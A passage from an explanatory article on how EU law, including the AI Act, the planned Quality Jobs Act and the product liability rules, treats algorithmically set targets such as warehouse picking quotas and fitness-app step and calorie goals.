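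In the example, however, the count is correct and a manager reviews the warnings. If a picker challenges one, the manager can confirm from the record that the picker handled 257 items and uphold the warning. The review would help only if the manager could also ask whether the target of 300 was reasonable.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits. Employers will have to tell workers about these systems and assign a competent person to oversee them. The companies that develop the systems will have to manage foreseeable risks to health and safety. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but are now expected to apply from December 2027.

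The duty to manage risks might lead a developer to warn employers against unsafe settings, or to make the software flag a quota that few people meet. But the Act doesn't limit the quota, and the employer may choose the number. The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out. A program that averages last month's output using a hand-written formula probably doesn't meet that definition, although the average could be just as hard to reach as a number from a more complicated model.

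### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act, which would extend protection beyond platforms. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published it by December 5, so the chapter's details aren't yet known.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require employers to assess a system's effects on health, safety and autonomy before introducing it and throughout its use. They also want employers to have to suspend harmful systems and to remain responsible for software they buy from outside suppliers. An assessment of the quota of 300 should show that most pickers can't meet it safely, and the employer would then have to suspend the system. Their proposed right to know which data and criteria a system uses would only help workers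 argue against the quota.

Even a strong proposal would take years to apply in warehouses. The European Parliament and national governments would first have to agree on it, and countries may then need time to change their own laws. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for countries to write it into national law.

### Goals in consumer apps

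The GDPR applies to fitness apps that people download for their own use, and it gives health data extra protection. Quota laws and the AI Act's employment rules don't cover this use of these apps. The AI Act does require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless that is obvious, and it bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Consumer law in the EU and the US prohibits misleading claims, such as a false promise that a step target will cure an illness. An app that claims to treat a disease may also have to meet medical device rules.

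None of these rules sets a maximum step target or a minimum calorie target. Even if an app calculates a low calorie target correctly, explains the formula and keeps the data private, the target could still be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

The EU's new rules on product liability may allow such a person to claim compensation. They treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. They will apply to products companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The person would still have to show that the app was defective and caused the harm, which could be difficult if they had the disorder before downloading it.
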